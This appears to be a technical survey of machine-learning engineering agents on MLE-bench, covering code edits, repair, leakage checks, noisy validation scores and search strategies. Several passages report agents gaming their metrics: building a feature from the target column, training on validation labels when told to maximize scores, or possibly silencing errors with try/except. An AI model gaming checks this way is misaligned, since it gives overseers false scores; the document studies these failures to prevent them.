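In the invented spooky-author run, program 1 counts single words and has a validation loss of 0.48. The next idea is to count pairs of neighbouring words as well. The core of program 1 looks like this:

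```python
fit, val = train_test_split(train, test_size=0.2, random_state=42)
vec = CountVectorizer()
X_fit = vec.fit_transform(fit.text)
X_val = vec.transform(val.text)
model = MultinomialNB().fit(X_fit, fit.author)
print(log_loss(val.author, model.predict_proba(X_val)))
```

The first line holds back a fifth of the labelled sentences. The next three turn text into word counts, the fifth trains a naive Bayes model, and the last prints the validation loss.

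An agent can carry out the idea by having the backbone model rewrite the whole program. According to *MLEvolve*, many agents, including ML-Master, do this at every step. The new program will probably count word pairs, but the model may also make other changes that can affect the score, such as changing the random seed, holding back a tenth of the data instead of a fifth, or building its vocabulary from all the sentences, including those it should hold back.

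Testing two programs on different random fifths of the data can change the difference in their losses by as much as the improvement itself. A fifth of the roughly 17,600 labelled sentences is about 3,520. If the losses of single sentences have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average over a random fifth has a standard error of about 0.013, and the difference between two programs tested on different fifths has a standard error of about 0.019. Much of a drop in loss from 0.48 to 0.45 could then be due to chance.

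The alternative is a diff, which lists only the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place:

```diff
-vec = CountVectorizer()
+vec = CountVectorizer(ngram_range=(1, 2))
```

The diff leaves the split, the metric and the model unchanged, so the agent tests both programs on the same sentences and can attribute the change in loss to the word pairs. It also saves time, because the backbone model generates one line instead of a program that may be hundreds of lines long. But a diff also leaves mistakes in place, so a fault in the original split carries over to every later version. Diffs also suit small changes better than large ones. Replacing naive Bayes with a pretrained language model would change nearly every line, so a rewrite is simpler.

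### A planner and a coder

MLEvolve divides each change between a planner and a coder, which are separate calls to the same backbone model. The planner works with modules, such as the model design or the training procedure, and uses earlier results to decide which modules to change and why. The coder works out how to make the change while keeping the rest of the program intact. It has three modes:

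- **Full** (MLEvolve's "base" mode) writes a complete program from scratch, mainly for first drafts.
- **Stepwise** writes one module at a time, for complex tasks with several stages.
- **Diff** replaces selected passages in a program that already works.

Even a simple idea can require several coordinated edits. In MLEvolve's run on detecting eye disease, the planner proposed adding a second image network. The plan was to create the network, pass each photograph through it and join the two networks' outputs. The coder also had to change the next layer to accept 4,096 numbers instead of 2,048, and register the new network with the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts a model during training. If the coder forgot to change the layer, the program would crash immediately. Failing to register the network would be worse, because the program would run normally without training the new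 network.

MLEvolve tested its planner and diffs by replacing both with one-shot generation. On the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions, medals fell from 18 to 16, golds fell from 12 to 9, and the average share of human entrants beaten fell from 88.4% to 84.1%. The test removed both at once, so it can't show which one helped. Like MLEvolve's other ablations, it has no error bars, so a difference of two medals could be chance.

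### Finding the block that matters

A diff keeps a change small, but the agent still has to decide which part of the program to change. In *MLE-STAR*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue that agents such as AIDE move from one step to another, for instance from feature engineering to model choice, before exploring either in depth. Their agent, MLE-STAR, runs experiments to choose which part to change.

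MLE-STAR first searches the web for four suitable models with example code. It writes a simple program for each and merges the best ones by averaging their predictions, as long as this improves the validation score. It then goes through four rounds of refinement:

1. The backbone model writes an ablation script, which retrains the current program with two or three of its parts changed or switched off.
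2. The model summarises the results and picks the block of code with the largest effect, preferably one it hasn't refined yet.
3. It writes four versions of that block in turn, using the scores of earlier versions to plan the next.
4. The agent keeps the best version if it beats the current program.

Nam and colleagues give an example from a Kaggle contest about passengers on a fictional spaceship. The reported accuracies correspond to these counts:

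| Version of the program | Correct out of 1,391 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,140 | 82.0% |
| Without rescaling numerical columns | 1,127 | 81.0% |
| Without converting categories to numbers | 1,097 | 78.9% |
| Without filling in missing values | 1,140 | 82.0% |

Converting categories has the largest effect, so the agent would work on that block next. One of its plans for this contest creates a yes-or-no column for each deck and side of the ship that appears in the passengers' cabin numbers.

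An ablation measures how much a block contributes now, but the agent needs an estimate of how much a better version would add. Switching off the conversion left the model with 7 columns instead of 26, so a drop was almost inevitable. A block that contributes nothing, such as filling in missing values here, may have the most room for improvement. The effect of rescaling, only 13 passengers, could easily be chance.

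The ablations also take time. In this example, the script trained four models to guide four refinements, so about half of the round's training went into choosing a target. MLE-STAR limits this time by using at most 30,000 training examples while it develops a program.

MLE-STAR won medals in 25 of 66 attempts on the Lite competitions and AIDE won 17, with both agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. This count leaves out MLE-STAR's last step, which combines several finished programs. Some of the gain surely comes from the web search, since AIDE relied mostly on ResNet, an image network from 2015, while MLE-STAR found newer ones. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the web search from that of refining single blocks of code. Nam and colleagues found that the first rounds brought the largest improvements and credit the ablations, but early gains tend to be the largest in almost any search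 process.

### Researchers, developers and reviewers

R&D-Agent pairs a researcher, which decides what to try, with a developer, which implements it. This division resembles MLEvolve's planner and coder. The main advantage of separating the roles is that the researcher can work from scores and the developer from error messages. A crash can then go back to the developer without counting against the idea.

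Other agents divide the work further. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) describes AutoKaggle, which has a reader, a planner, a developer, a reviewer and a summarizer. They work through a competition in six fixed phases, from understanding the background to building and validating a model, using a library of tested tools. Two of the phases, data cleaning and feature engineering, suit tabular data better than images or audio.

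A reviewer can also enforce the rule that each experiment changes only one thing. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which a supervisor sets the goals and inspects the work every ten steps, an implementer writes the code, and a reviewer can reject it before a full run. The reviewer allows extra changes only when the main one requires them, such as a new batch size for a different model. The agent makes each change on a separate branch in Git, a system that records versions of code, and returns to the last good version if the change fails. After settling on an approach, the agent enters a tuning phase in which the reviewer rejects any edit to the model, the algorithm or the data processing.

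The rule is hard to follow. In a contest on detecting breast cancer in X-rays, one of Pro² Agent's changes combined larger images with focal loss and raised the validation score from 0.258 to 0.351. The next change used a larger network and doubled the number of passes over the training data, and the score fell to 0.044. The developers blame unstable training in the larger network. They may be right, but the agent also changed the length of training, so the result can't confirm their explanation.

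### Repairing a program

If the coder implements the word pairs as `ngram_range=2`, the program stops with an error because this setting must be a pair of numbers. In single-turn repair, the scaffold gives the backbone model the program and the error message, and the model returns a corrected program without running anything itself. If the new version also crashes, the scaffold can prompt the model again. MLE-STAR repeats this up to a limit, then goes back to the latest version that ran without crashing. MLEvolve also looks up similar errors it has already fixed.

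MLE-STAR's prompts forbid using Python's `try` and `except` to ignore errors. These keywords let a program continue after an error, so the model could otherwise "repair" a failure to load half the data by skipping that half.

Single-turn repair works well when the error message identifies the cause, as it does here, but less well when the cause lies in the data. If a program crashes because a few image files are empty, the model can only guess this from the message, whereas an engineer would open the folder and look.

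AIRA2's workers can do the same, because they run commands and read the output before they submit a candidate. Each session keeps its state, so a worker that has loaded a dataset can try a fix on a hundred rows without reloading it. The output also includes how long each command took, which helps the model judge whether a full run will finish in time.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared these interactive workers with single-turn prompts. Both versions used Gemini 3 Pro and eight GPUs, and each attempted all 30 MLE-bench-30 competitions three times.

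| Running time | Mean percentile rank, interactive | Mean percentile rank, single-turn | Gap in points | Medals out of 90, interactive | Medals out of 90, single-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 54.4 | 5.5 | 35 | 30 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 68.6 | 3.2 | 52 | 47 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 73.7 | 2.3 | 55 | 54 |

The shrinking gap suggests that interactivity mainly saves time. By 72 hours the single-turn version had passed the interactive version's 24-hour result. It can catch up because the scaffold passes each attempt's terminal output and errors to the next, which lets the agent debug over several candidates instead of within one. However, each average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so even the gap at three hours could be chance. Comparing the two versions competition by competition would give a more reliable answer, since much of that error probably reflects how widely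 the competitions differ in difficulty.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also argue that interactive workers are essential for complex tasks that single-turn prompts can't handle, but their average results don't show this limit on single-turn prompts. They expect interactive workers to help more on tasks that require web browsing or other outside tools, but they did not test such tasks.

Some failures produce no error message. In a contest on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms, AIRA2 gave its model a second quantity to predict during training, and the score fell. The backbone model identified from the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of a nine-hour limit and that the loss was still falling. AIRA2 kept the idea, trained a larger model for longer and reached the bronze threshold. An agent that used only the score would probably have dropped the idea. The developers chose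 to present this single case, so it shows that such diagnosis is possible but not how often it succeeds.

### Checks before and after a run

A typo in the line that writes the predictions may not crash the program until after hours of training. MLEvolve therefore has a language model review each program before running it, looking for wrong names, missing imports, suspicious patterns and the wrong metric. Pro² Agent tries its first complete program on a few small batches of data to check memory use and whether the loss behaves normally. During full runs, a monitor stops any program whose loss becomes infinite or undefined.

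Other checks look for data leakage, which occurs when information from the validation or test data influences training. A common form is filling in passengers' missing ages with the median from the training and test data combined. MLE-STAR extracts the part of the program that prepares the data, uses the backbone model to check it for leakage, and replaces it if necessary. Here, the corrected program computes the median from the training data alone.

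Leakage can be much more harmful than this. When Nam and colleagues switched off the leakage checker in the spaceship contest, the agent built a feature from the column it was supposed to predict. Validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, so the search would have scored this program as a clear improvement. But test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%, because that column doesn't exist in the test data.

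MLE-STAR also checks whether its first program uses all the data provided. In a contest on predicting the properties of materials, Gemini 2.0 Flash loaded the main table and ignored separate files describing the position of each atom. Adding those files reduced the error from 0.0591 to 0.0559.

After a run, the scaffold has to find the score in the program's output. MLE-STAR requires every program to print the score after a fixed phrase, which makes it easy to find but doesn't help if the program prints the wrong number. MLEvolve, like AIDE, has a language model extract the score from the log. Extraction errors can mislead the search even when the program is correct, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that fragile parsing often produces missing or wrong scores.

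The leakage and review checks also depend on a language model's judgement. If the same model wrote the program, it may miss its own mistakes for the same reason it made them.

### What a valid submission shows

The valid-submission rate is the share of attempts that produce a file the benchmark can grade. The table compares it with the share of attempts that beat the median human entrant.

| Agent | Backbone model | Competitions | Valid | Above median |
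|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 75 | 82.8% | 29.4% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 75 | 53.3% | 40.4% |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 75 | 93.3% | 44.9% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75 | 100% | 76.0% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 3.1 Pro as supervisor | 75 | 100% | 84.0% |
| AIDE | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 78.8% | 39.4% |
| MLE-STAR | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 95.5% | 63.6% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the scaffold matters, because AIDE and MLE-STAR use the same model on the same tasks. AIDE failed in 14 of 66 attempts, producing no file in eight and a file that the benchmark rejected in six. MLE-STAR failed in three. The difference between AIDE's 82.8% and MLEvolve's 100% is weaker evidence about their scaffolds, because MLEvolve used a much newer model.

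A newer model doesn't always produce more valid submissions, though. Chen and colleagues, the developers of MARS, ran AIDE on the 15 high-complexity competitions and got 31 valid submissions out of 45 with Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 25 with Gemini 3 Pro. AIDE still won eight medals with the newer model and seven with the older one. The newer model may have written more ambitious programs that failed more often, but these totals aren't enough to confirm that.

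R&D-Agent has the lowest valid-submission rate in the table, but its valid submissions beat the median about 76% of the time, as often as MLEvolve's. This comparison probably favors R&D-Agent, because it seems to have failed mainly on hard competitions. Its valid-submission rate on the high-complexity ones was only 33.3%. It produced exactly 40 valid submissions in each of its three runs, so the failures probably had a recurring cause.

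A correctly formatted submission file can still contain wrong predictions because of a bug. Suppose the spooky-author program has a correctly measured validation loss of 0.45 but swaps the columns for Poe and Lovecraft when it writes its predictions. Most of the predictions for those two authors would be wrong, but the file would pass the benchmark's format check because it has the right columns and its probabilities add up to one. The validation score wouldn't reveal the error either. The agent could catch it by passing the held-back sentences through the same code that writes the submission and scoring the resulting file. That test wouldn't help if the bug were in the scoring code. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a program with such a bug, which reported a perfect loss whatever it predicted.

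## Choosing the final submission from noisy validation scores

An agent can produce dozens or hundreds of working programs in a day of searching, but it can submit only one. Most agents submit the program with the best validation score. On average, that program does worse on the test data than its validation score suggests, because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. The difference between the chosen program's validation and test performance is called the generalization gap.

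### Why the best score is too good

Suppose an agent has written 100 programs that all have a true accuracy of 0.800, and each validation score misses the true value by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Some programs will score 0.79 and others 0.81. The best of the 100 will score about 0.825 on average, although it is no better than the rest. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected overstatement is

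κ × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and κ is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. It is 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. A much longer search therefore adds little to the overstatement, while halving the noise halves it.

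Real programs differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. In Hu and Tang's model, the genuine share of its lead over the average candidate is s² / (s² + σ²), where s is the standard deviation of true quality. If programs are scored on accuracy and σ is 0.01, 90% of the lead is genuine when s is 0.03, but only 20% when s is 0.005. Noise therefore matters most late in a run, when the agent is comparing small refinements of the same good program.

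An overstated validation score does harm only when noise leads the agent to choose a worse program. If 100 programs are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the agent submits. With the same independent errors of 0.01, a program that is truly better by 0.005 scores lower than the worse one 36% of the time, and one that is better by 0.02 does so 8% of the time. In practice, scores from programs' own validation splits were right about test performance only 72.2% of the time, according to *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026).

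Noise can also misdirect the search. A program whose score is inflated by luck stays at the top until a later program beats that inflated score, even if some later programs are better. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Greedy agents such as AIDE are especially prone to it.

### Four sources of error

Some of the noise comes from how a program happens to split its data. On the spooky-author task, this can account for much of an apparent improvement. Five-fold cross-validation reduces this noise because it tests the program on every labelled sentence.

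Repeated use of one validation set can cause overfitting even if the split never changes. The agent keeps a change if it improves the score on that set, and later programs inherit it. After hundreds of such decisions, a program may fit the quirks of the validation set better than it fits new data. Hu and Tang measured this in a related setting, where language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. Each loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small, fixed set of questions. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 unused questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. These loops edited prompts rather than training programs, but their rule for keeping changes is much like AIDE's.

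Bugs in the scoring code can do far more damage. The program with a perfect loss that Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe came from a contest on predicting which of two chatbots' answers a person preferred, or whether they called it a tie. The program stored the correct outcomes as text, such as "winner_model_a", but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned a loss of 0.0 every time. A greedy search would keep returning to this program until time ran out, since no correctly scored program could beat it.

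Most agents also rely on self-reported metrics, so two programs' scores may not be comparable even if neither has a bug. One program might drop the most difficult rows before scoring, while another might tune an ensemble's weights on the same examples it then uses to measure accuracy. Either choice can improve the reported score without any deliberate tampering, and the search favours whichever program reports the better score.

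### How much a perfect choice would gain

In 2025, Toledo and colleagues measured how much these errors lower the medal rate. They let four agents search as usual, using validation scores, but then picked the final program by its test score, which an agent would never have in practice. This oracle selection would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. With DeepSeek R1 as the backbone model, the agents normally won medals in about 40% to 47% of attempts on the 22 MLE-bench Lite tasks. Each of these agents ran 20 times per task, far more than in most comparisons of agents.

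They also tried using test scores throughout, to guide the search as well as to make the final choice:

| Agent | Gain in medal rate from using test scores throughout (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 9.4 |
| Evolutionary search | 12.4 |
| Greedy search with Toledo and colleagues' operators | 15.0 |
| AIDE | 16.6 |

For tree search and evolutionary search, using test scores only to pick the final program improved results as much as using them throughout. These agents had found better programs than the ones they submitted. For the two greedy agents, picking the final program by test score closed more than 60% of the gap between using validation scores and using test scores throughout. The rest of the gap came from the search, which is plausible because a greedy agent that follows a misleading score spends all its later effort on the wrong program.

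These gains are upper limits on what a better selection rule could achieve. The test set is also a finite sample, so an oracle that picks the highest test score benefits partly from luck. Given 100 equally good programs, it would still appear to improve on the agent's choice. Toledo and colleagues found an improvement of about 10% when they counted the best test result among the three programs with the highest validation scores. This method also picks by test score, so it benefits from luck too, and an agent on MLE-bench can't submit three programs and keep the best result.

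The gap also grew over time. During AIDE's 24-hour runs, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising, while its actual medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues extended some runs to 90 hours, with ten runs per task. Their tree-search agent began to decline after about 50 hours. Their greedy agent reached a medal rate of about 53% and then declined too, although its validation scores were still improving. They interpreted this as overfitting and called it a fundamental limit on long searches.

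### Hidden Consistent Evaluation

In March 2026, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, proposed a different explanation and a remedy. Their agent AIRA2 uses a protocol they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Before the search begins, they randomly divide the labelled data into three parts, which stay the same for every program and every run:

| Part | Share of labelled data | Purpose | Can the agent see the labels? |
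|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 80% | Training models | Yes |
| Search set | 10% | Scoring candidates during the search | No |
| Selection set | 10% | Choosing the final submission | No |

When a worker finishes a program, AIRA2's central program runs it in a separate environment and scores its predictions on the search set. The worker sees only the score. The selection set does not influence the search. When time runs out, AIRA2 scores the candidates on the selection set and submits the best-scoring one.

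On the spooky-author task, this leaves about 14,080 sentences for training and 1,760 for each of the other two sets. If the losses of single sentences have a standard deviation of 0.8, a score on 1,760 sentences has a standard error of 0.019. A cross-validation score on all 17,600 sentences would have a standard error of about 0.006, so each AIRA2 score is less precise. But every program is scored on the same 1,760 sentences. If those sentences are hard, all the scores get worse, and most of the error cancels when the agent compares programs.

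The protocol gives up a fifth of the training data, and AIRA2 doesn't retrain the final program on the full set afterwards. Someone also has to prepare the split for each task, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect agents to do this themselves eventually. Because AIRA2 picks the highest score on the selection set, that score still slightly overestimates the program's quality. An unbiased estimate needs data that wasn't used to make any choice. Hu and Tang found that 64 questions set aside in this way were enough to remove the average bias in their loops' reported gains, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

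To measure the benefit, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on the 30 competitions of MLE-bench-30 with the protocol and with self-reported scores. They put the gain at 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. The averages in their main results imply slightly larger gaps:

| Running time | Mean percentile rank, hidden evaluation | Mean percentile rank, self-reported | Gap in points | Gold medal rate, hidden evaluation | Gold medal rate, self-reported |
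|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 | 20.0% | 12.9% |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 | 32.2% | 30.7% |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 | 36.7% | 32.7% |

These are large effects compared with the standard errors of about 4 points. With the protocol, AIRA2 kept improving until the end of the run and showed no decline. Its final choices came within about 4 percentile points of an oracle's. (This figure isn't comparable with the 9 to 13 points in the earlier experiment, which are differences in medal rate.)

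After 24 hours, the two versions won gold almost equally often, although their average ranks differed by 15 points. The self-reporting version evidently could still produce excellent programs, but its other attempts ranked much worse. Occasionally choosing a very bad program, such as one with an invalid score, would be more likely to produce this pattern than mild overfitting on every task.

### Overfitting or inconsistent measurement?

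Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the decline in the 2025 study came from inconsistent evaluation, not overfitting. Their main evidence comes from choosing AIRA2's final program in two ways: by its score on the search set, which the agent tries to improve for up to 72 hours, and by its score on the selection set, which the search never uses. If the agent had overfitted to the search set, choosing by that set should have given worse test results, with the gap growing over the run. Instead, the two methods performed almost equally well, and test performance kept rising with both.

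This is good evidence that reusing the search set did little harm in AIRA2. It doesn't establish what went wrong in 2025, because the protocol fixed the split, hid the labels, moved scoring outside the agent and separated search from selection all at once. In the older setup, programs had the validation labels in their working data and could fit to them directly, for example by tuning a decision threshold. That would be real overfitting, and hiding the labels would prevent it. Comparing the search and selection sets can't test this explanation, since AIRA2's workers could see neither set of labels. Adding the four changes one at a time would be a more informative experiment.

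The 16.5-point gap after three hours supports Hambardzumyan and colleagues' case. By then the agent had made few decisions based on its validation scores, so gradual overfitting can't explain a gap that large. However, they also blame lucky data splits, which seem a less likely cause than faulty or incomparable scoring code. Toledo and colleagues' prompts asked for five-fold cross-validation, and a program that follows this instruction tests its models on every labelled example, however it draws the folds.

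The decline itself is also somewhat doubtful. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say they reproduced it with self-reported scores, but the average percentile rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, which is a plateau given the standard error. The medal rate rose slightly, from 46.5% to 47.5%.

A 72-hour run of AIRA2 was long enough to compare with the 2025 results, even though the earlier runs lasted 90 hours, because AIRA2 used eight GPUs and the 2025 agents used one. The tree-search agent declined after 50 GPU-hours. AIRA2 reached that amount in a little over six hours and used 576 GPU-hours in total. The test is weaker evidence about searches ten or a hundred times larger, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues accept that true overfitting may appear as agents get more computing power.

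Relying on one benchmark is a more serious limitation. MLE-bench's rebuilt test sets are mostly random slices of the original training data, so the search, selection and test sets closely resemble one another. In many real applications, the data change after the engineer builds the model. A hidden evaluation set from last year could then be consistent and still lead to the wrong program being chosen.

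Two later studies provide some independent evidence. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared agents' final choices with an oracle's on MLE-bench, using GLM 5.2 as the backbone model. The agent's choices fell 6.8 percentile points short of the oracle's when it started each program from scratch, but only 1.9 points short when it worked in one continuous session. They suggest that the continuous session reused the same validation code, which made its scores easier to compare. The oracle's choice was better with three parallel sessions than with one, but the final submissions were about equally good because the agent chose less accurately among the programs.

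This supports the view that consistency matters and suggests that an agent can achieve much of it without hidden labels. But a single session also tends to produce similar programs, and choosing among them with an oracle helps less when they are nearly alike. The smaller shortfall may therefore reflect less variety as well as better measurement.

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, tested six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks outside Kaggle. Their framework runs the experiments, keeps the test data separate and shows agents only validation results. They measured improvement as a share of each metric's full range, so a gain of 0.10 on an accuracy task means ten percentage points. The average difference between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, depending on the agent. The average test improvement ranged from 0.13 to 0.19, so the gap was about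 an eighth to a third of the gain, even under controlled evaluation. The gap includes both noise and overfitting, because Zou and colleagues counted differences in both directions, including cases where a program did better on the test data than in validation. They found no significant relationship between the size of the gap and an agent's final performance.

### Why short descriptions limit overfitting

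Agents that check hundreds of programs against the same validation examples overfit less than one might expect. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose that this is because successful machine-learning strategies can be described briefly. A program can overfit to a validation set only if information about that set has influenced it. If all this information has to pass through a short message, only a limited number of programs can result, and it is unlikely that any of them scores much better on the validation set than it would on new data.

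The mathematics starts with a single model that someone has fixed before seeing the validation data. With n validation examples, the probability that its measured error rate differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. If the message can take M different values, there are at most M possible models. The probability that any of them is off by more than ε is then at most M times as large. Setting this probability equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

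ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

With 5,000 validation examples and a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05), the bound is 1.9 percentage points for one model and 4.2 for a million possible models. It grows slowly with M because only the logarithm of M appears in the formula. The bound also holds however many times the agent looked at its scores before settling on a message.

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea with agents built on Claude Opus. On eight datasets, ranging from census records to language modelling, an "explorer" agent used numerical validation scores to search for good models. Whenever it set a new best score, another agent compressed its strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, which typically named a type of model and a few training settings. A fresh "reproducer" agent received only this prompt and the training data. It came within 5% of the explorer's validation performance, or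 beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. With an empty prompt, reproducers only matched the explorer's earliest results, so the prompts contained useful information.

They also replaced the explorer's scores with a single bit per model, indicating whether the model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, the explorer did at least as well on unseen data as it had with full scores. The guarantee for this setup is more useful because it covers the explorer's own models. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible patterns of feedback leading to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, the guarantee limits the gap between validation accuracy and accuracy on unseen data to 4.7 points at that stage. The actual gaps on the five classification datasets were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

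The guarantee for the 32-token prompts is much weaker. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the formula allows an error of almost 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely even though useful prompts contain familiar terms. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model. The support for compressibility therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

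To try to make the theory fail, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples with their labels and told them to maximize validation performance at all costs. On some datasets, they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. The explorers soon began training on the validation data. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer in every one of those 38 cases, but in only six of the other 64. Failure to reproduce a result from a short description could therefore serve as a warning of overfitting, though there would be some false alarms and each check would require an extra training run.

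These results support both sides of the dispute over the 2025 decline. Agents that saw only scores overfitted very little during searches of up to several hundred steps, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues would expect. But agents that could see the validation labels overfitted badly, which makes it more plausible that some of the earlier decline was due to real overfitting and that hiding the labels helped to stop it. The comparison isn't exact, because Toledo and colleagues did not tell their agents to maximize validation scores by any means.

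It is also uncertain how far the results apply to Kaggle tasks. Apart from the stress test, the validation sets contained at least 5,000 examples. A competition with 1,000 labelled examples would leave AIRA2 with a search set of only 100, on which a score has a standard error of 4 points if the true accuracy is 80%. The 5% tolerance is also wide for a leaderboard. If the explorer reached 94% accuracy, a reproducer could be 4.7 points worse and still count as a match, while a fraction of a point can decide a medal in a crowded contest. A 32-token prompt may capture the main strategy but miss the small adjustments that separate bronze from no medal, and noisy validation scores are least reliable for judging those adjustments.

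## What search strategy and extra compute contribute

Published agents differ in many ways at once, so the best evidence about search strategy and computing power comes from experiments that vary one of the two, hold most other things fixed and repeat every run. Ablations such as MLEvolve's are weaker evidence because they appear to be based on single runs.

### Search policies crossed with operators

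Toledo and colleagues used AIRA-dojo to test combinations of search policies and operators on the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions. Each agent had one H200 GPU for 24 hours and could run any single program for up to four hours. With DeepSeek R1, each agent attempted every competition 20 times, for a total of 440 attempts per agent.

They first kept AIDE's operators and changed only the policy. Replacing greedy selection with MCTS made little difference to the medal rate, whether the exploration constant was 0, 0.25 or 0.75. Evolutionary search brought no gain either. Removing AIDE's notes on earlier attempts also left the medal rate almost unchanged. They concluded that the operators were the bottleneck, and rewrote them in three ways:

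- **Complexity.** The prompt asks for a simple change while a program has few children and for a more ambitious one once it has at least five.
- **Memory.** When the model improves a program, it sees notes only on that program's existing children, which encourages it to try something different. When it debugs, it sees the whole chain of earlier repairs, so it is less likely to undo one fix with the next.
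- **Reasoning.** The prompts encourage the model to think at length before it answers. The new operators generated about twice as many tokens as the old ones.

With greedy search, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%, about 25 extra medals in 440 attempts. Switching from greedy search to MCTS then raised it to about 47%. In their summary, Toledo and colleagues report a total rise from 39.6% to 47.7%. By either set of figures, the operators account for most of the gain and the search policy for roughly two points. With OpenAI's o3 as the backbone model, greedy search and MCTS won medals about equally often. MCTS won gold more often than greedy search with o3, but less often with R1.

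The ranking also depended on how long the agents ran. There was a notable gap between greedy search and MCTS at 3 hours, but it had narrowed by 10 hours. The agents separated clearly only after 19 hours, so a study with a 12-hour limit could easily have reached a different conclusion.

Plain AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 45.9% of attempts in AIRA-dojo, compared with 35.2% in the published results for the same agent and model. This difference is larger than the effect of either the operators or the search policy. Toledo and colleagues credit their software environment, but they also used a much more powerful GPU than the A10 in the original experiments. Because the setup can affect scores this much, results from different laboratories are a poor basis for comparing search strategies.

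They also found that agents' rankings can change when each agent has only a few runs per competition. They recommend at least 10 runs per competition, preferably 20, even if that means using fewer competitions. Running 22 competitions ten times takes about as many attempts as running all 75 three times, and gives a much more reliable estimate for each competition.

### Could noisy scores have hidden a benefit?

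Hambardzumyan and colleagues accept that better policies brought no significant gain with the old operators, but say evaluation noise confounds the finding. This objection is reasonable because MCTS decides where to search by comparing validation scores, and if those scores are wrong, a good policy may look no better than a crude one.

Toledo and colleagues also let agents search with test scores, which allows a partial check on the effect of noise. Adding the gains from that experiment to the ordinary medal rates gives about 60% for greedy search with the new operators, 57% for MCTS with the same operators and 56% for plain AIDE. Accurate scores therefore helped greedy search more than MCTS and reversed their order. We would expect the opposite if noise had been hiding an advantage for MCTS.

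The check has two weaknesses. The agents were graded on the same test scores that had guided their search, which probably makes greedy search look better than it is. The check also left out MCTS with AIDE's old operators, the combination in dispute. Hambardzumyan and colleagues didn't settle the matter either, because they never compared greedy search with MCTS under their hidden evaluation. Running the original grid of policies and operators under that evaluation would settle it.

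### Six strategies with one code editor

Zou and colleagues built FML-bench, published in May 2026, to separate an agent's strategy from the tools around it. Its 18 tasks come from ten areas of machine-learning research, including privacy, fairness and learning from few labels. The agent must improve working code for a published method, whereas in a Kaggle competition it starts with an empty file.

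All six agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, which makes one call to the model per edit. Each agent kept its own prompts, memory and rule for choosing what to try next. A run lasted 100 steps. Each step was one execution of the task's validation command, so an agent could deliberate for any length of time between steps. Each agent ran three times on every task, for a total of 324 runs.

The simplest agent was Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, which maintains a single version of the code and keeps a change only if it improves the validation score. The most elaborate was The AI Scientist v2, which runs a tree search in four stages, from a basic implementation to final refinements, and keeps a journal of its experiments. The scores below are average improvements in test score, as a share of each metric's range. The last column, calculated from the published task scores, leaves out two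 tasks.

| Agent | Search strategy | All 18 tasks | Without two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages | 0.193 | 0.165 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy, one version at a time | 0.192 | 0.157 |
| AIDE | Greedy tree | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution on islands | 0.151 | 0.157 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, one after another | 0.132 | 0.145 |
| AIRA | MCTS | 0.132 | 0.143 |

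More complex search did not guarantee a better result. The greedy agent nearly tied with the best tree search, and AIRA, the MCTS agent from AIRA-dojo, shared the lowest average and did worst in head-to-head comparisons.

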